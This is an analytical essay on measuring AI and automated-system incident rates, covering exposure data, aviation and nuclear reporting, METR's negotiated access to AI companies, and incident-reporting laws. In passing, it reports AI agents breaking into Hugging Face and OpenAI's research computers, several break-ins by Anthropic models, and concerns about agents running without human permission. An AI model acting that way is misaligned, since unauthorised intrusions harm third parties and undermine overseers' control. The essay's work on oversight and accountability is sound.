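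The last step adjusts for press attention, using Google searches for "deepfake". But a real increase in fraud also leads more people to search for the term, so the adjustment can remove part of the increase it is meant to isolate. Coverage can also lead to more coverage. Four days after the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model", the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale.

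Even with good mileage data, the vehicle case had too few incidents to support a model with six phases. There were 75 incidents in 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. A constant rate would leave about 56% of months empty by chance, so the empty months are not evidence of distinct phases. Abraham and colleagues conclude that models like theirs are inadequate for determining risk and should inform a panel of experts who make the decision. A panel can use knowledge that is not in the data, but the result depends on who sits on it.

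### The insurers' index

Trout and colleagues built indexes of incidents and usage for their report on insuring AI agents, which includes contributors from several insurers. These indexes also show only a trend. They imply that incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% from 2023 to 2025. The direction is fairly robust, since the ratio still falls by more than 70% without Gemini's user numbers.

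Inflated token counts and fading press interest in familiar failures could both exaggerate the fall. Missed incidents could explain all of it only if the chance of an incident reaching the index had dropped by about 80% in two years. Company reports of blocked misuse create a bias in the other direction, because more disclosure raises the incident index without any additional harm.

An insurer needs more than a falling ratio because the cost of a claim matters as much as the number of claims. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast an invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. One fault could therefore cause losses for many policyholders at once.

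### Harms that stay unclassifiable

The monitoring-question method works best for accidents that companies must report. For automated vehicles, Mengesha and colleagues divide NHTSA's counts of 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 by an estimated 57 million and 187 million miles driven. The rate falls from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and they put a weight of 91% on "mitigating". They do not adjust for NHTSA's looser reporting rules from June 2025, but those rules would have had to remove more than 700 crashes from the 2025 count to explain the whole fall.

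Rates are much harder to estimate for deliberate harms such as fraud and cyberattacks. The exposure is the number of attempts, which attackers do not report and victims often do not notice.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms using Verizon's annual reports on data breaches. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most entries did not give the firm's size, so the fall may be noise. Almost every recorded incident at a large firm was a successful breach, probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that did not. The researchers declined to give a classification because they could measure neither harm nor exposure.

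Incident counts are better for deepfake investment scams. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but about 62,000 involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Older surveys suggest that about one victim in 20 complains to a government agency or consumer body. If that rate still holds, the actual number of victims would be about 20 times any of these figures.

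The choice of denominator could reverse the trend. The number of US adults online has hardly changed, so complaints per internet user, a measure of the danger to the public, rose by about half. If the number of scam attempts quadrupled over the same period (an invented figure), complaints per attempt would have fallen by more than 60%. That rate measures how well people resist each attempt. Mengesha and colleagues think it is probably falling but do not have the data to classify it.

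The trend in a harm can be impossible to classify even when no attacker is involved. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two wrongful arrests in 2024 that followed a facial-recognition error, and nobody keeps a full inventory of searches by state and local police. The missing records may exist, as they may for cyberattacks. Police departments know which searches they ran. Financial firms report breaches directly to government authorities, which may already hold enough data to classify the trend in cyberattacks.

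## Independent access to exposure data

Police forces and chatbot companies know how much their AI systems are used, but outsiders have to estimate it. Aviation and nuclear power largely avoid this problem because operators report their flying or running time to a public body in a fixed unit, and other people hold records that could expose a false figure.

### Flight hours and reactor hours

US airlines report their departures and hours flown to the Department of Transportation every month. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, publishes airline accident rates per 100,000 flight hours and per 100,000 departures. Both units are useful because many accidents happen around takeoff and landing. An airline that flies one-hour trips takes off ten times as often per hour flown as one that flies ten-hour trips, so it can have a higher accident rate per hour even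 if each of its flights is just as safe.

An airline would find it hard to inflate its flight hours. Air traffic controllers log its flights, airports bill it for landings, and federal rules require it to track each aircraft's time in service because maintenance schedules depend on it. An airline that exaggerated its hours in traffic reports would have to exaggerate them in its maintenance records too, or the two would disagree, and it would then have to pay for inspections early. Private flying lacks most of these safeguards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates private flying hours from a survey of aircraft owners, so the denominator of the accident rate is less certain.

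Overlapping records also help with the numerator, the count of incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, cites an estimate that 91% of commercial aircraft collisions with wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute.

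For reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks unplanned scrams (emergency shutdowns) per 7,000 hours in which the reactor was critical, meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction. That is about 80% of a year. Plants submit both figures every quarter:

**scram rate = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the same quarters**

A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 critical hours scores 1.75, and a score above 3 brings extra scrutiny. Reporting is formally voluntary, but federal rules require plants to give the regulator complete and accurate information. The commission also stations inspectors at every plant, and they check samples of the figures against operating logs. An inflated count of critical hours would not match the metered electricity that the plant sent to the grid.

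Business customers' invoices for the tokens they use could serve as a similar second record of paid AI use. Free chatbot conversations have no such record.

### What METR may see and publish

Outside access to AI developers' internal data comes mostly through agreements that the companies negotiate with evaluators such as METR. According to Lin and colleagues, the operator in any such arrangement usually has the best data but also the greatest stake in the result, while an independent evaluator may lack the data for a meaningful comparison.

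METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that the information included non-public details of internal usage. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose.

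The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this an improvement on earlier agreements. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response. But a company could leave silently any time before it approved the release of any of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. If companies with worse findings were more likely to leave, the report would be too favorable.

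The companies could also redact or anonymize their own information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that needing good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It contested few redactions, sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These compromises may be reasonable in a first look at internal risks, but they would seriously limit a report on incident rates, which customers and regulators want largely so they can compare companies.

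METR had closer access to a single event when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

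OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and those dates excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own research computers. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, so the investigators paraphrased others.

The published report explains the incident well but does not give a precise rate. About 700 agents joined the attack, out of "tens of thousands" that OpenAI had launched. The share that took part would be 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 0.8% if it launched 90,000. As with Anthropic's hacking tests, neither figure describes ordinary use.

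Anthropic's later agreement, covering the four break-ins by its own models, gives METR eight weeks to investigate, which both sides can agree to extend. Anthropic promised access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allowed its staff to share confidential information. While preparing material for the investigation, Anthropic found the batch of transcripts it had overlooked, so outside access helped even before METR read anything.

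In October, Anthropic went further and began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

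METR's publications that autumn show how much the terms of its access still varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal version of the report, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more access and Anthropic could no longer veto publication, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

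| Arrangement | What METR saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Internal models, and information on AI use and monitoring | Leave silently or redact, but not approve the final report |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Set the dates and redact non-public information |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact |
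| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive internal data | Redact, but not stop METR from disclosing that it had |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model and some company information | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text |

The last row comes from a summary that METR (2026) published in November. When a company gives evaluators wider access, it has more to redact, so evaluators can learn more without readers seeing more of the evidence. An evaluator's published conclusions are still useful if the evaluator is free to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

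These arrangements target catastrophic risks and particular incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent reasoned and whether training caused the behavior. An evaluator could produce an incident rate only if the agreement also let it see and publish total usage.

### The firings at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who feel free to answer its questions. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead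 of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

OpenAI disputes this, saying an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not specify in its statement what the researchers had shared. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

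The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee could have shared something the company had not cleared while doing an assigned job. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Anthropic's written permission for employees to share confidential information with METR reduces that uncertainty. California law protects certain AI safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not include private evaluators among those recipients.

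### What the law requires in December 2026

Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. The table covers the main duties in the EU and these two states.

| Law | Who has a duty | What they must report or share | Does it require usage data? |
|---|---|---|---|
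| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office | Not routinely, though the office can request information |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or medical devices | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days, to national authorities | Not with the incident report |
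| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Data that approved researchers need to study systemic risks | Yes |

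The duty for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. That in effect postpones the incident duty too, because the duty applies only to systems the rules class as high-risk.

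California's law took effect in January 2026. Companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymized annual summary from 2027. Without usage figures, readers cannot calculate an incident rate from that summary.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outsiders a denominator for incident rates. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users every six months, and stricter duties apply to those that the Commission designates as having at least 45 million. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data from these services. A company can object that release would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but the regulator decides. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge.

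The access rules are of limited use for AI incident rates because they apply only to designated platforms and search engines, which leaves out robotaxis and most coding agents. Chatbots may qualify if they offer search. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, but the stricter duties begin only after the Commission designates a service. Monthly users are also a crude measure of exposure, although an approved researcher could request a better one.

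### The senators' letter to NHTSA

US federal rules do not require robotaxi companies to report mileage or AI developers to report usage totals. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to expand the Standing General Order so that companies would have to disclose miles traveled, the number of vehicles in use, road types and operating conditions. The Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety statistics prompted their letter, which Senator Markey's office released.

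The senators also want companies to hand over the data and methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA does not require companies to validate these claims or submit them for independent checking. The senators also ask for reports of events without a crash, such as sudden stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles. Such reports would cover incidents like Waymo's entry into a closed freeway.

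The senators asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims itself or requested the underlying data, and why it allowed Tesla to redact crash details. They asked for answers by July 6. NHTSA has described its order as an early-warning tool for finding defects, not a means of comparing companies. The senators accept that description of the current rules but argue that the agency should change them because companies use safety statistics to promote cars on public roads.

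Data on mileage by road type would have made the main dispute over Tesla's driver assistance much easier to resolve. However, the letter does not bind NHTSA, and even if reporting were mandatory, the figures could still be wrong unless someone checked them.

Outside evaluation of AI developers still depends on voluntary promises. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

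### Objections and partial remedies

Transcripts can contain medical questions, company code or passwords, so privacy is a good reason to restrict access to them. It is a weak reason to withhold totals, such as the number of sessions in a quarter, which don't reveal anything about any one user. Detailed breakdowns need more care, because regional figures may reveal a hospital's activity if it is the only one in the region using the product. A company can avoid this by combining small groups before it publishes.

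Trade secrets are harder to protect because a checkable rate reveals the exposure. If a company reports 20 incidents at a rate of 0.5 per million tool calls, anyone can work out that its agents made 40 million calls. Leaving out the count doesn't help much if the company publishes a confidence interval, because the interval's width reveals roughly how many incidents occurred. Publishing the figures a few months late would make the total less useful to rivals. Waymo publishes its mileage every quarter, so at least one company can evidently tolerate the commercial harm.

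A third party can hold a company's data when the company will not publish them. Pooling data from several manufacturers, as MITRE did for driver assistance, shows whether a technology works. But if the third party publishes results only for the group, the average can conceal one company's poor record. A regulator could instead let the third party publish each company's rate and keep the totals confidential.

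A third party that holds exposure data becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive material to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. In a separate post on security, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A breach would expose less if the third party held only usage totals instead of transcripts.

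An auditor can test totals without copying the whole database. If a robotaxi company claims 10 million miles, the auditor can pick 60 of those miles at random and check each one's trip against charging records, toll payments and odometer readings. If all 60 are genuine, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of claimed miles that are false. Checking 300 miles would lower that limit to 1%, which matters when comparing fleets with similar crash rates.

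The auditor should test incidents in the opposite direction, starting with crashes from police or insurance files and looking for them in the company's list. A company that wants a lower rate has a reason to add miles and omit crashes, and sampling its own crash list cannot reveal the omissions. For AI agents, customer complaints and insurance claims could serve the same purpose, though they would miss harm that nobody noticed.

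The cost of access depends on what outsiders request. Developers already keep most of the logs needed to count their sessions and tool calls, so publishing those totals should be cheap. Investigating what an agent did is expensive, as METR's computing bill at OpenAI shows. A regulator could collect totals from every large company and review transcripts only for severe incidents or suspicious figures.

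The most serious objection is that publishing findings could hurt companies that look into their incidents. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted it. More generally, Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems usually serve either learning or accountability, because people are reluctant to volunteer mistakes to an agency that can fine them.

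In aviation, pilots can report errors in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers. These protected reports are good for finding hazards, but they cannot be used to calculate an incident rate, because the share of incidents that gets reported is unknown. AI companies could receive similar protection for reporting near misses while still having to report severe harm. Mandatory reporting of usage totals would need little such protection, because a company does not admit a mistake by stating how many sessions it ran.

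Scaling up counts from random samples also removes part of the disadvantage of searching more. Suppose two companies have the same amount of use. If one searches half of its transcripts and finds 50 incidents, and the other searches 5% and finds five, the estimate is 100 incidents for both. The more thorough company gets a narrower interval, 74 to 132 instead of 32 to 233. It would still face more lawsuits and bad press from the extra cases it found, so legal protection would remain useful.

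### What a checkable rate must state

Access to exposure data is of limited use if a company's claim is too vague to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify AI companies' safety claims before the companies make standardized claims that anyone could verify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled measures. Incident rates are an easier case because their parts are known: a count of incidents and a measure of exposure.

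Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect operational data to a claim. It covers many of the same points as the RAVE checklist but applies to any deployed AI system. They advise starting with the claim and then choosing data that could support it, rather than basing the claim on whatever logs are available. The contract's five requirements, applied to an incident rate, are as follows.

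| Requirement | What the published rate must state |
|---|---|
| Construct | What counts as an incident, and why that outcome represents the kind of safety claimed |
| Exposure | The unit of use and the total |
| Domain | Which users, places, product versions and dates the rate covers |
| Capture | How the company searched for incidents, how much use it searched and what it probably missed |
| Governance | Who had access to the data, who chose the comparison, and who could edit or block the result |

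Companies need to plan for this before release, because if an agent's logs don't record whether a person was supervising, nobody can later separate supervised hours from unsupervised ones. Lin and colleagues present the contract as a concept and have not tested it as a procedure. The contract also doesn't cover statistical methods, so a published rate still needs a count and a confidence interval.

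Suppose a company announces that "serious incidents with our coding agent are extremely rare and falling". Rewritten to meet the contract, with invented figures, the claim might read:

> From July to September 2026, paying customers ran 40 million sessions with version 3 of our coding agent, which made 1.6 billion tool calls and ran for 4 million agent-hours. These totals exclude internal tests and 12 million sessions whose transcripts we do not keep. A serious incident is one in which the agent, without permission, deleted customer data that the customer could not restore or sent private data outside the customer's organization, regardless of fault. We searched a random 4 million sessions, and reviewers confirmed 18 incidents. Our search caught 45 of 50 planted incidents, so we estimate 5 incidents per million sessions (95% interval 3.0 to 7.9, allowing only for chance in the count). The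 same search of 4 million sessions from the previous quarter, when customers used version 2, found 24 incidents. An outside auditor, whom we paid, compared our session totals with customers' invoices and checked our incident list against a sample of complaints. The auditor chose which invoices and complaints to check and published its findings. We could redact customers' names from the report but not otherwise edit or block it.

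An outsider can now recalculate the rate, convert it to a rate per tool call or agent-hour, and estimate that about 200 serious incidents happened across the 40 million sessions. The revised version leaves out the claim that incidents are "falling", because a drop from 24 to 18 could easily be chance. It also leaves out "extremely rare", since customers can decide for themselves whether 5 per million is rare enough for the data they would give the agent.
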